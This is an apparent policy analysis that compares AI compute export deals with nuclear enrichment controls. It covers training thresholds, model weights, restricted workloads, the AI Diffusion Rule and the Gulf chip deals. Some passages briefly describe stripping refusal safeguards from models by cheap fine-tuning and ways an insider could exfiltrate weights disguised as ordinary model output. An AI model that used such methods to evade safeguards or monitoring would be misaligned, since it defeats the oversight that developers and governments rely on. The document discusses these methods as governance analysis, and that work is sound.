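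A court can order local employees to hand over a key they hold. A company can prevent this by letting only staff in the United States release the key, though the government can still threaten the company's permits and property. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* mentions proposals for "data embassies", which would place data stored in Gulf data centres under American jurisdiction. That status would give a company legal grounds to refuse an order, but it would not stop a government that decided to ignore it. According to the article, Gulf states might try to seize control of the chips if AI became important enough to them.

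### The five features applied to weights

Readable weights are very close to a finished capability. A host that has them and the 35,000 chips from the earlier example only has to load the files instead of training for 17 days, so its breakout time is negligible.

However, weights are useless without chips, and the number of chips determines how much work the model can do. Chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so suppose that utilisation is 10 percent. A rack of 72 chips running the 300-billion-weight model would then produce about 60,000 fragments of text a second, enough for about 1,200 copies of the model working at 50 fragments a second each. The 35,000-chip cluster could run about 580,000 copies. A thief who runs the stolen weights on a few racks therefore gains far less than a host that takes over a full data centre. By contrast, 50 kilograms of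 uranium enriched to 93 percent is enough for a gun-type bomb, however many centrifuges its owner has.

Civil and military weights do not differ even in degree, since a hospital and an army can run the same file. A general objection to nuclear comparisons, made in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article (2024), is that nuclear programmes have a sharp division between civil and military uses and AI has none. Negotiators could still restrict only the models trained with the most compute, but the compute threshold would shift over time here too.

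A host country doesn't technically need local weights, because its banks and hospitals can send their requests abroad. Storing weights requires no identifiable plant, so an inspector looking for a hidden copy would be searching for something the size of a paperback. Inspecting data centres would help only if the weights were used at large scale.

Measurement is almost useless for detecting whether someone has copied model weights. Nuclear inspectors rely on material accountancy, which means comparing a plant's records of material entering and leaving with the quantity they find there. If 20 kilograms are missing, someone may have diverted them. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so an inspector would find nothing missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the limits of the nuclear precedent, since nothing comparable to the physical constraints on fissile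 material prevents someone with access to weights from copying and distributing them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* likewise argues that governments can control nuclear technology because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce.

For the same reason, the right of return in a Section 123 agreement has no useful equivalent for model weights. Officials can weigh the uranium a partner returns, but a host could delete a model in front of witnesses and keep another copy.

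Sastry and colleagues admit that there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". Weights are as easy to copy as a bomb design but, unlike a design, they give anyone who has chips nearly everything else needed to run the model. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity and that governments should set up controls before weights become widely available, because the weights cannot be recovered afterwards.

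### The weight controls in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has tried once to control model weights directly. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new export category for model weights and limited how many chips each country could import. Its formal text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), cites official fears that advanced models could support military and intelligence applications and offensive cyber operations, and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

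The law firm Kelley Drye summarises the main provision in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Exporting the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer has not published them, to any country required a licence if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS would presume against granting a licence for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries, which included Japan, Britain and Germany.

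An exception for storage shows that officials were worried more about who held model weights than about where they were held. According to the regulatory text from BIS (2025), approved data centre operators could keep controlled weights in most other countries, provided that a company from the United States or one of the 18 partners owned or operated the facility and met strict security conditions. An American company could have run its best model in Abu Dhabi, while an Emirati company had little chance of getting a licence to hold the same weights nearby.

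It also placed few limits on the use of models. Foreign customers could send requests to a controlled model, and BIS said it would restrict such access only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. Approved operators could fine-tune a controlled model with up to a quarter of the operations used to train the original. For a model at the threshold, that is 2.5×10^25 operations, nearly 14,000 times the amount in the earlier example of tuning a model on military text.

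Openly released models were exempt. In *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025), the law firm Milbank attributes this to the government's assessment at the time of the risks and benefits of such models. The exemption also covered the act of publishing, so a developer that could not send its weights to a company in Brazil could still post them publicly. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published one, even if it had used more than 10^26. Restricting such a model would have achieved little, since anyone could download an equally capable one.

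Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to Just Security, the Trump administration announced on 12 May that it would rescind the rule. The controls on weights were therefore never tested in practice, so they show how officials would draft such a restriction but not whether it works.

### Weights made with American chips

The rule also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. If someone trained a closed model above the threshold abroad on advanced chips subject to American export controls, the weights fell under those controls too. Fine-tuning or compressing the model made no difference. A French company that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer.

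This closely resembles the nuclear rule on material produced using supplied equipment. If a partner uses its own uranium in an American-supplied reactor, it needs American approval to separate the plutonium that forms, even though the uranium came from elsewhere. In both cases the supplier gives up the machine but keeps some control over what it produces. American officials came closer to writing this part of the enrichment comparison into AI law than any other part.

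The legal basis differs, though. A nuclear partner accepts these terms in an agreement it has negotiated and signed, whereas BIS imposed its terms by regulation on anyone in the world who used the chips. Those terms would have applied very widely because American companies supply most of the world's AI chips. IFP estimates that they produced about 11 million in 2025, compared with 200,000 to 805,000 made in China. A compute deal could give the same claim a firmer legal basis by having the host agree to it.

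Tracing weights to their source would be harder than tracing plutonium. Inspectors can use a reactor's design and operating history to estimate how much plutonium it has made, and then check the used fuel. Nothing in a file of weights reliably shows which chips produced it, so a supplier would depend on the developer's and data centre's records. BIS seems to have expected this problem. It warned cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the group of close partners to train a controlled model carried a substantial risk of unlicensed export, because weights are digital.

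### What open-weight models do to a ban on hosting

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. In August, Microsoft (2026) posted a letter supporting such models, which describes them as available for anyone to download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models match the capabilities of closed systems after only a few months.

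A ban on hosting frontier weights would therefore withhold a given capability from a host for only a few months, until the host could download a similar model. That delay may still be useful. A new ability to break into computers, for instance, is probably most dangerous before defenders have had time to use it on their own systems. But the ban would protect only a temporary lead, whereas a country can renounce enrichment for decades without enriched uranium becoming freely available.

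Extending the ban to open weights would be impractical. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools can run compressed versions on consumer hardware. To enforce a general ban, a host country's government would have to search laptops. It would also give up what Gomes considers one of the most viable ways for a country that cannot train models to gain its own AI capability.

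A supplier also cannot attach conditions to a published model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, says that developers who release weights give up control over what users do with them and cannot revoke access. Users can also remove a model's training to refuse certain requests. Gomes cites findings from Britain's AI Security Institute that this takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, outsiders can no longer detect misuse or verify what the models are for.

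A strict American ban might also lead the host to use Chinese weights instead of American ones. IFP describes Chinese companies selling "all-in-one" machines that combine chips with open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Most of the buyers are in China, and exports appear small so far, but the models can be downloaded without the machines. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, recommend stronger American support for open models to counter the influence China hopes to gain from its own. A supplier that followed their advice would encourage hosts to hold weights.

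Gomes also argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards informal channels and foreign providers that nobody audits. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes largely from chip smuggling and from employees using prohibited AI tools at work, not from governments that accepted a ban in exchange for something they wanted. Still, as good open weights spread, the bottleneck moves to the chips needed to run them at scale, which the supplier provides in a compute deal.

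### Frontier weights in Gulf data centres

There is little public evidence on whether American companies keep frontier weights in the Gulf, or where. Just Security reported that G42, an Emirati AI company, would receive a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year planned for the Emirates. The rest would go to American companies operating data centres on the same campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is a partner in the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE. If it serves its models from that cluster, copies of the weights must be in the cluster's memory, but this is an inference from how hosting works and doesn't establish who holds the keys.

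When Just Security reviewed the deals in 2025, it was unclear what physical and cyber security the United States would require, who could use the data centres remotely, and whether G42 would own the whole cluster and rent parts of it to American companies. Ownership matters because the owner controls the power, the building and many of the staff. The supplier may since have settled these points in contracts or export licences that outsiders cannot see.

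Proposals for securing such sites are much more specific. The Diffusion Rule would have required data centres holding controlled weights to meet the security requirements for FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of approval for cloud services that handle the US government's unclassified data. An outside assessor would have attested to this every year. Server areas would have had to be windowless, and each site would have needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators would also have had to vet staff, store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, although BIS did not specify those procedures.

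BIS also addressed slow theft through legitimate connections. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions such as answering requests. For a 600-gigabyte model, the six-month rate is 38 kilobytes a second. The single rack described above would produce around 240 kilobytes of ordinary text a second, at four bytes a fragment, so an insider who could disguise the weights as answers could extract them in a month. A busy data centre cannot serve its customers while keeping its output below the six-month rate, which explains why BIS also restricted what the interface could do.

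IFP proposes lighter requirements for the government's current AI export programme. It recommends security plans, resale restrictions and audit rights as a baseline for large projects. It would reserve FedRAMP High and similar measures for high-risk destinations, where it would also consider chips that report their location. These standards would protect considerably against hackers and dishonest employees, but much less against the host's own government, which controls the police, the courts and the electricity supply.

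### Is hosting the benefit that the host is buying?

The main objection to treating hosting as the sensitive step is that hosting may be what the country is paying for. A country can tolerate a ban on enrichment because it still gets its reactor and electricity. But if it pays for an AI data centre and is not allowed to keep good models there, it is in the same position as a country that buys a reactor and is not allowed to fuel it.

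IFP's account of the market supports this. Only 33 countries had any public cloud computing for AI within their borders in mid-2025, and many governments have laws that restrict sending data abroad. IFP argues that for most countries, American-operated AI computing on their own soil would satisfy the key demands for sovereignty because it would keep data in the country, give the government jurisdiction over the facility and reduce dependence on sites overseas. A host country would get none of these benefits if it had to send every request to a data center in the United States.

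The objection is strong against a ban on hosting but weaker against a ban on holding readable weights. If an American company runs a frontier model in the host country and keeps the decryption keys in the United States, local hospitals can use the model without sending patient records abroad, and the host's government never has a copy that it can move or alter. Some enrichment proposals are similar, with a foreign supplier running a "black box" plant that the host cannot look inside.

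The host would still lack security of supply. Imported weights are more secure than imported reactor fuel only if the host holds the keys, because the model then keeps working after deliveries stop. If the supplier controls the keys, it can shut the model down within hours, whereas a reactor can keep running on the fuel already loaded. IFP observes that most countries want American technology without American dependency, and a sealed model would give them the technology but leave them dependent. These countries also value jurisdiction over the model, but full jurisdiction would let them compel a local operator, so a supplier cannot grant it and still be confident that its weights are secure.

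Custody of the keys controls copying of the model but does little to limit its use. The host's defence ministry could open an ordinary account with the American operator and use the sealed model to plan logistics or analyse satellite images, without stealing the weights. If the operator also offers fine-tuning, the ministry may be able to change how the model behaves. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents.

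## Are particular workloads the sensitive step, or is there none?

A defence ministry that opens an ordinary account with an American operator breaks no rule on training or weights, yet its use of the model may be what the supplier wanted to prevent. An agreement could address this by leaving training and hosting unrestricted and listing the workloads that a host must not run, which would make those workloads the sensitive step.

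BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule that took effect in November, lists some of the workloads that worry American officials: the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Offensive cyber operations, biological design and military intelligence all fit within these categories. Automated AI research falls outside them, but it could matter more than any of the other workloads because it produces better models for all of them.

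None of these four workloads needs an identifiable plant. A rack of 72 chips can run about 1,200 copies of the 300-billion-weight model from the earlier examples. The 35,000-chip cluster has 486 such racks, so a forbidden job might need only one rack, or 0.2 percent of the site. An operator's instruments would also reveal little about a job's purpose, because an army's training run can draw the same power as a drug company's. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers using signs such as power draw and network traffic have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, but only in data centres where nobody was trying to fool them.

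### Offensive cyber operations and biological design

An attack on a computer network often starts with a search for a software flaw. The attacker writes code that exploits the flaw, uses it to enter the network, and moves through the network to steal data or disable machines. Security teams do much of the same work on their own systems, since they must find a flaw before they can repair it and may write exploit code to show that it is serious. The two workloads can be identical until someone uses the code on a system without its owner's permission.

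This is like enrichment in one respect. A country that makes reactor fuel has done 71 percent of the work towards weapons-grade uranium, and a security agency with a long list of unrepaired flaws has done much of the work towards attacking anyone else who runs the same software. The agency's breakout time could be hours. But its last step is to decide whom to target, whereas the last step towards weapons-grade uranium is more enrichment, so negotiators have no equivalent of the 20 percent line. A host could promise not to attack anyone, but it could hardly promise to stop testing its own banks and power grid.

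A deal could set a numerical limit on a model's capability instead of on the workload. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes, without endorsing, a rule that developers would stop training a large model if its offensive cyber capability reached a set level on an objective benchmark. An inspector could check that, but the rule would also deny defenders the same capability.

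Governments have also agreed to restrict a purpose without limiting capabilities. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use offensive cyber operations to steal intellectual property. Neither country gave up any tools, which presumably made the pledge easier to accept. That also meant inspectors could not have verified compliance by counting anything.

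In biological design, specialised models propose new proteins or predict how a mutation will change a virus, while general models advise people on laboratory work. Both kinds of computation are less of a bottleneck than uranium enrichment, because a design harms nobody until someone makes it in a laboratory. Governments can separately control some of the steps needed to make it, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

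Negotiators could write a narrower prohibition for biology than for cyber operations, for example by listing certain pathogens and forbidding any work to make them spread more easily or resist treatment. This would affect few customers of a commercial data centre, although vaccine researchers sometimes need to know which mutations would help a virus escape immunity. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans developing biological weapons, but as Klyman and Piliero point out, no global agency is responsible for inspections under it. A compute deal could add to the convention by requiring operators to check who is asking for this kind of work.

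### Automated AI research

In automated AI research, AI systems propose ways to improve a model, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. Of the four workloads, this one works most like enrichment. Just as each centrifuge in a cascade passes slightly richer gas to the next, each model can help build a slightly better one, which then does the next round of research.

Automated research could also quickly undermine a limit on training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would cut the 17-day training run to half a day in two years. Automated research might make the same progress in one year.

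A host that only wants to run imported models has little need for this research, much as a country that buys its fuel has little need for centrifuges. But the boundary is unclear, because a bank that uses AI to improve its own fraud-detection model is also automating AI research on a small scale. Inspectors could count chip-hours from the workload logs that Dean and Larsen propose, if developers labelled their jobs honestly.

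The product of AI research is harder to measure than the effort. An engineer can use the SWU formula to calculate what another month of enrichment will yield, but nobody can do that for a month of AI research. The research's most valuable result may be a better training method, which a researcher can describe in an email. A host could therefore benefit from research done in another country, and a supplier that found no such research on the host's cluster would have learned little about what the host's developers knew.

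### Military intelligence and targeting

An army can use AI to search satellite images for vehicles, translate intercepted messages, and combine both into a list of targets. Unlike enrichment, these tasks are themselves military uses. A country that enriches uranium still has to build a weapon, so inspectors who catch it early have time to react. A supplier that discovers a targeting workload is too late to prevent it. A promise to avoid such work is a peaceful-use assurance, and what it covers depends on how the agreement defines "military".

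Civil versions of military workloads are common. A model that counts tanks in satellite images can also count lorries or olive trees, and a company that translates news reports uses the same software as an agency that translates intercepts. Few governments would agree to keep AI out of their armed forces altogether, though they might agree to keep military work off a particular cluster. Suppliers do not always want such restrictions either. When the United States relaxed its controls on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, it eased sales of military equipment along with AI chips.

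| Workload | Civil work that looks much the same | Can a host give it up? | What an inspector could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | Testing one's own systems for flaws | The attacks, but not the testing | A model's score on hacking tests |
| Biological design | Drug and vaccine research | Yes, if the list of banned work is short | Requests that mention listed pathogens |
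| Automated AI research | Ordinary machine-learning work | Probably, if it only runs imported models | Chip-hours that developers label as research |
| Military intelligence and targeting | Mapping, crop surveys, translation | Rarely | Very little, because the results are secret |

Biological design and automated AI research are the strongest candidates for the sensitive step. Negotiators can define the dangerous biology fairly precisely, and most hosts could do without frontier AI research. But neither workload leaves inspectors with evidence as informative as a uranium sample.

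### When the number of copies is the capability

All four workloads become more powerful with more chips, so the amount of inference may matter more than its purpose. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. One agent that finds software flaws is useful to a security team, but half a million of them could examine much of the software another country depends on.

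Suppose an agent has to generate ten million tokens to check one program for flaws, which takes 2.3 days at 50 tokens a second. The full cluster can run about 580,000 copies of the model, so it could check 580,000 programs in that time. A single rack running the same weights would take about three years, and by then many of the flaws would no longer be useful because the owners would have repaired or replaced the programs.

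A university needs years to train one physicist, but an operator with spare chips can start another thousand copies of a model in minutes. This difference weakens one common argument for treating AI as an ordinary technology. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that AI is only one of several things that could help a country acquire weapons of mass destruction. More physics PhDs would help too, and governments do not regulate degrees as they do weapons.

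Running more copies of an AI agent helps most with work that splits into many independent pieces, such as searching software for flaws or sorting intercepted messages. But if each step of a task depends on the result of the last, a thousand agents may finish no sooner than one. Biologists still have to wait for cells to grow, and an army that generates half a million intelligence reports has a limited number of officers to read them.

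American export policy now treats running models as a concern, as well as training them. The Commerce Department's May 2025 guidance dealt with training. The November 2026 rule is meant to keep certain foreign companies from getting enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Officials evidently found it practical to exempt a harmless workload by name and restrict the rest by the amount of computing power.

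Large-scale inference matches two of the five features better than the individual workloads do. It needs thousands of chips, which the supplier can locate, and an operator can count the hours they run. But the host also needs large-scale inference to serve hospitals and banks, so a deal could only cap how much the host runs.

It is hard to say where to set such a cap. Take a country of ten million people in which everyone uses one copy of the model for ten minutes a day. That keeps an average of about 69,000 copies busy, which requires about 4,200 chips. If instead a million workers each run one agent for eight hours a day, the country needs about 333,000 copies and 20,000 chips. Both are plausible civil uses. A reactor needs a predictable amount of fuel each year, so inspectors can see when an enrichment plant is larger than its civil purpose requires. Civil demand for AI has no such limit,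 so a host could justify almost any number of chips.

### A US rule about purpose: the May 2025 guidance

The United States has tried to regulate training according to what the model is for. On 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on chips for training AI models, warning companies that they may need a licence if they have "knowledge" that a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement covers training for parties headquartered in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes, including China.

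It covers three ways of helping to train such a model. A company may need a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will do the training. The same applies to a change of use or user for chips already abroad. Americans may also need a licence to provide support or services for the training, even if they supply no chips.

The statement sets no threshold for training compute. Two Chinese companies could train models of the same size, by the same method, in the same foreign data centre, and only one might trigger a licence requirement. The difference would be that its model will interpret intercepted messages, while the other company's will forecast a retailer's orders. To apply an enrichment rule, by contrast, inspectors only have to measure the uranium.

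A rule about purpose depends on what the supplier knows. American export law counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and BIS adds that exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding awkward questions. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that although the guidance is not a regulation, it gives exporters knowledge that can trigger a licence requirement for goods they could otherwise have shipped freely. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, its list of restricted trading partners, even if it has not broken the export rules.

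These incentives to check customers are real, but they work best against a customer who is careless or already notorious. A company that plans to train a model for an intelligence agency has good reason to misstate the model's purpose, and a general-purpose model may end up with the agency even if nobody intended that when training it.

The May 2025 guidance probably still stands, because it interprets older "catch-all" controls on dangerous end uses, which do not depend on the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its export category for model weights. It also describes a period of uncertainty after May 2025 about parts of the rule that had reinforced earlier guidance, so an exporter would be wise to ask whether the May 2025 guidance still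 applies.

The statement matters less in practice than it did. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. A rule about purpose was therefore one of the few ways to restrict a Chinese customer renting chips in a third country. The new rule covers many of those customers based on where they are headquartered and how much computing they receive, so officials no longer have to prove what a model is for.

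### The argument that nothing corresponds to enrichment

The difficulties with training, weights and workloads may have a common cause. Critics of the nuclear comparison have made an argument that can be put in four steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every part of an economy.
2. The same training run, and the same finished model, can serve civil and military ends.
3. A host therefore cannot have the civil benefit without the step that creates the military risk.
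4. Banning that step would amount to banning the technology, which a host that wants AI will not accept.

Hatz traces the general-purpose objection to several critics, including Klyman and Piliero. AI Frontiers supports it by arguing that nuclear power provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb, whereas the most common uses of AI are likely to be commercial. It is hard to dispute that AI has more uses than uranium. But governments restrict particular chemicals even though chemistry also has many uses, so the argument needs its later steps.

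Klyman and Piliero put the second step in terms of enrichment. They write that "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems", so a system that helps scientists make new drugs could help a terrorist make neurotoxins. They argue that the line is clear in nuclear technology, because a country can run reactors without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing. They are right about what a country needs for nuclear power, but the nuclear line is less clear than they suggest. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so negotiators drew a line at 20 percent enrichment. Reprocessing has civil uses too, and Japan has had its used fuel reprocessed for them.

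The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a host country cannot have the benefits of AI without the risky step. A country can run models that others trained, so it can give up frontier training and still use AI in its hospitals. It can also use a sealed model whose weights it never reads. It still needs inference, so the argument works against a ban on running capable models, but much less well against a ban on training them.

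A critic can repair the argument, however. If a host gives up training but keeps an imported model, its army can still use that model. Giving up inference would deny the model to the army, but also to the host's hospitals. On this version of the argument, the steps a host can give up without losing civilian uses do little to prevent military use, and the step that would prevent it is the one the host is paying for. Enrichment is different because a country without it can have reactors but will struggle to get a uranium bomb. None of the candidates considered so far restricts military use in this way while preserving civilian use.

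Two further objections do not depend on AI being general-purpose. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons have binary value, since even one old bomb changes a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. If so, a host never crosses a line that would justify an emergency response, and the supplier has to decide how much capability is too much. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might one day create such a line by giving its creator a lasting lead.

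Stewart (2023) raises a more basic difficulty in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. Nobody has established how AI would cause a catastrophe as clearly as they have for nuclear weapons, and states need to agree on how to define a threat before they act together against it. Stewart was writing about artificial general intelligence, not compute deals, but the same problem arises in a negotiation. Enrichment is sensitive because it is a step towards a bomb, whereas the parties to a compute deal may not agree on what they are trying to prevent. A supplier that fears cyber attacks would pick a different step from one that fears AI-designed pathogens, and a host might fear neither. Governments have become more specific about what they fear since 2023, as the list in the November 2026 rule shows, though that list comes from only one government.

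Afina and Lewis (2023) go further in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, arguing that the parallel between AI and nuclear weapons distorts the conversation about regulation. That worry is reasonable when the comparison is made in speeches, but it is less of a problem when negotiators use the comparison to test a particular clause.

### Can an imperfect match still be useful?

One reply is Hatz's point that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. The nuclear case also provides terms for describing the differences precisely. For example, a 2024 study by Hickey, included in Hatz's review, draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Hickey argues that future checks on AI will depend on making it easier to tell civilian systems from military ones, or permitted systems from restricted ones.

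In a compute deal, a host could run government and commercial work on separate clusters with different operators, so that inspectors would at least know which site to watch. But Hatz only defends studying the analogy and does not defend the claim that AI has a sensitive step. A critic could accept everything in the review and still conclude that nothing in AI corresponds to enrichment.

Another reply is that a restriction can be useful without closely matching enrichment. Section 123 agreements combine several imperfect controls, including advance approval, storage limits and a right to demand material back. A supplier could likewise cap the number of chips, require its consent for training runs above a certain size, and accept that some military use will continue. Among the critics, Klyman and Piliero agree that governments can control computing power, though they think preventing misuse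 of a finished model will be next to impossible. AI Frontiers grants that export controls can delay competitors from catching up.

Nuclear inspections also started out weaker than they are now. Baker recounts that the IAEA's earlier system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, although others discovered the weapons programmes, or the countries abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. An early compute deal might similarly be worth having for the experience it provides.

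This reply is persuasive for caps but less so for consent over workloads. To approve each job, the supplier would need to know what every bank, hospital and ministry was doing with the cluster, and its own companies may be competing with some of them. A cap requires a country to give up a known quantity of computing, but a supplier's veto over workloads would also require it to give up its privacy. Even then, the supplier would have to trust the customer's description of each job.

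Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that domestic laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or their uses. A compute deal could apply the same idea by specifying which companies may use the cluster and what each must disclose. A list of customers would be easier to check than a list of purposes, but a permitted company could still do forbidden work for someone else.

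### Frontier weights plus enough chips

The sensitive step might also be a combination of advanced model weights and large numbers of chips. A host with the best weights but only a few chips can run only a few copies of the model, while a host with thousands of chips but only old models has less capable AI. The supplier worries most about a host that has both and can use them without asking permission.

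The plutonium route to a bomb provides a precedent because it requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Negotiators did not have to ban reactors, because a country without reprocessing cannot extract the plutonium from its used fuel. A compute deal could similarly let the host run older or openly published models on any number of chips, but allow readable copies of frontier weights on only ten racks. On the earlier assumptions, those racks could run about 12,000 copies. Anyone who wanted more would have to use a sealed model whose keys the supplier held.

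This answers the corrected version of the critics' argument better than any single candidate does. Hospitals could use frontier models at scale through the sealed service, but the host's army could not secretly run half a million copies of a model it controlled. The supplier could refuse military customers or limit their use. An army could still do a lot with 12,000 copies, so the deal would limit the scale of military use without preventing it. A limit on scale fits the fact that AI becomes useful to an army gradually.

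The combination also does better on the five features. It is closer to a bottleneck than weights or chips alone, large clusters are identifiable, and negotiators could set the limit as a number of copies. They would need to revise that number regularly, though, because engineers keep finding ways to run more copies of a model on the same chips, and the definition of a frontier model also changes.

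Its main weakness is how quickly a host could combine the two parts. Building a reprocessing plant takes years, but a 600-gigabyte file of model weights can be transferred over a fast link in eight minutes. If the host already has 486 racks, its breakout time is roughly the time it needs to steal or download the weights. A host that can wait a few months for an open-weight model of similar capability doesn't need to steal them.

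A lasting restriction would therefore have to fall mainly on the chips. Chips are not much like uranium either, since an owner can resell them or rent them to someone on another continent, and they are likely to be outdated within a few years. But the supplier knows how many it has delivered. Negotiators could ban plutonium reprocessing plants because the host mainly wanted the reactor, whereas a host that signs a compute deal usually wants both the chips and the best models to run on them.

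## What compute deals and export rules have restricted so far

Governments have bargained over chips far more than over models or workloads. Their deals, along with American export rules and draft rules, contain five kinds of conditions: who may own or use the chips, where the chips may go, how the buyer must secure them, what the buyer must invest, and what anyone may compute on them. Only the last kind restricts an activity, as a promise not to enrich uranium does. Examples would include a pledge not to train models above a certain size and a ban on hosting the weights of frontier models.

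### The Microsoft–G42 partnership of 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Earlier that year G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The sale helped prepare the way for Microsoft's investment, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. But the stakes went to a new investment vehicle controlled by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, who also controls G42, so he kept control of them after the sale.

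Microsoft also said the partnership rested on binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments about the secure and responsible development of AI. Company investments seldom come with such promises, which made the deal slightly similar to a nuclear cooperation agreement. The full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rules out any particular workload.

### Country limits in the Diffusion Rule

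The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set the first general limits on how much AI computing power a country could import. The United States and its 18 closest partners could buy freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most others had a national allowance. The countries with an allowance included the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, which could get advanced chips only under licence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

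BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bits in each number it works on. A Blackwell Ultra chip scores 40,000 in 8-bit arithmetic (5,000 × 8) and 60,000 in 4-bit arithmetic (15,000 × 4), and BIS uses the higher score.

Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP in total by the end of 2027. That equals about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or 13,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, did not count towards the total.

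Large cloud companies could build beyond the allowances if they won approval as trusted operators under an existing data centre authorisation, which BIS updated for this purpose. An approved company based in the United States or a partner country had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in those countries and could place no more than 7 percent in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

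These limits control where chips go. They would have slowed a host that wanted to train a frontier model but not stopped it, since 13,000 Blackwell Ultra chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 44 days on the assumptions used earlier. The rule, which BIS never enforced, restricted computation directly only through its controls on model weights, by capping how far approved operators could fine-tune a controlled model.

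### The Gulf deals of 2025

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the Emirates reached a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. G42 would also lead construction of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. If all the chips were Blackwell Ultras, one year's imports would total 30 billion TPP, or 38 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country over three years without special approvals.

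The split between G42 and the American companies is a condition on who owns and uses the chips. The bargain also included investment. The Commerce Department later said that, under its agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both countries had agreed to invest in the United States. The best-known figure for Saudi Arabia comes from Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, which announced 600,000 chips over three years, according to Leber and colleagues.

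The chips were delayed because older rules still required a licence for every sale to either country. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. G42 had sought 100,000 a year. Leber and colleagues add that officials reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

The department made the authorisations conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not say what these were. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged it to publish them. The institute suggested that clear standards should cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries, all of which concern how the buyer secures the chips.

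The public terms would not stop either company from using its 35,000 chips for the 17-day training run described earlier. Banning such a run would have denied the Gulf states some of what they hoped to buy. Leber and colleagues say officials there expected chips that could let G42 or Humain train their own frontier models.

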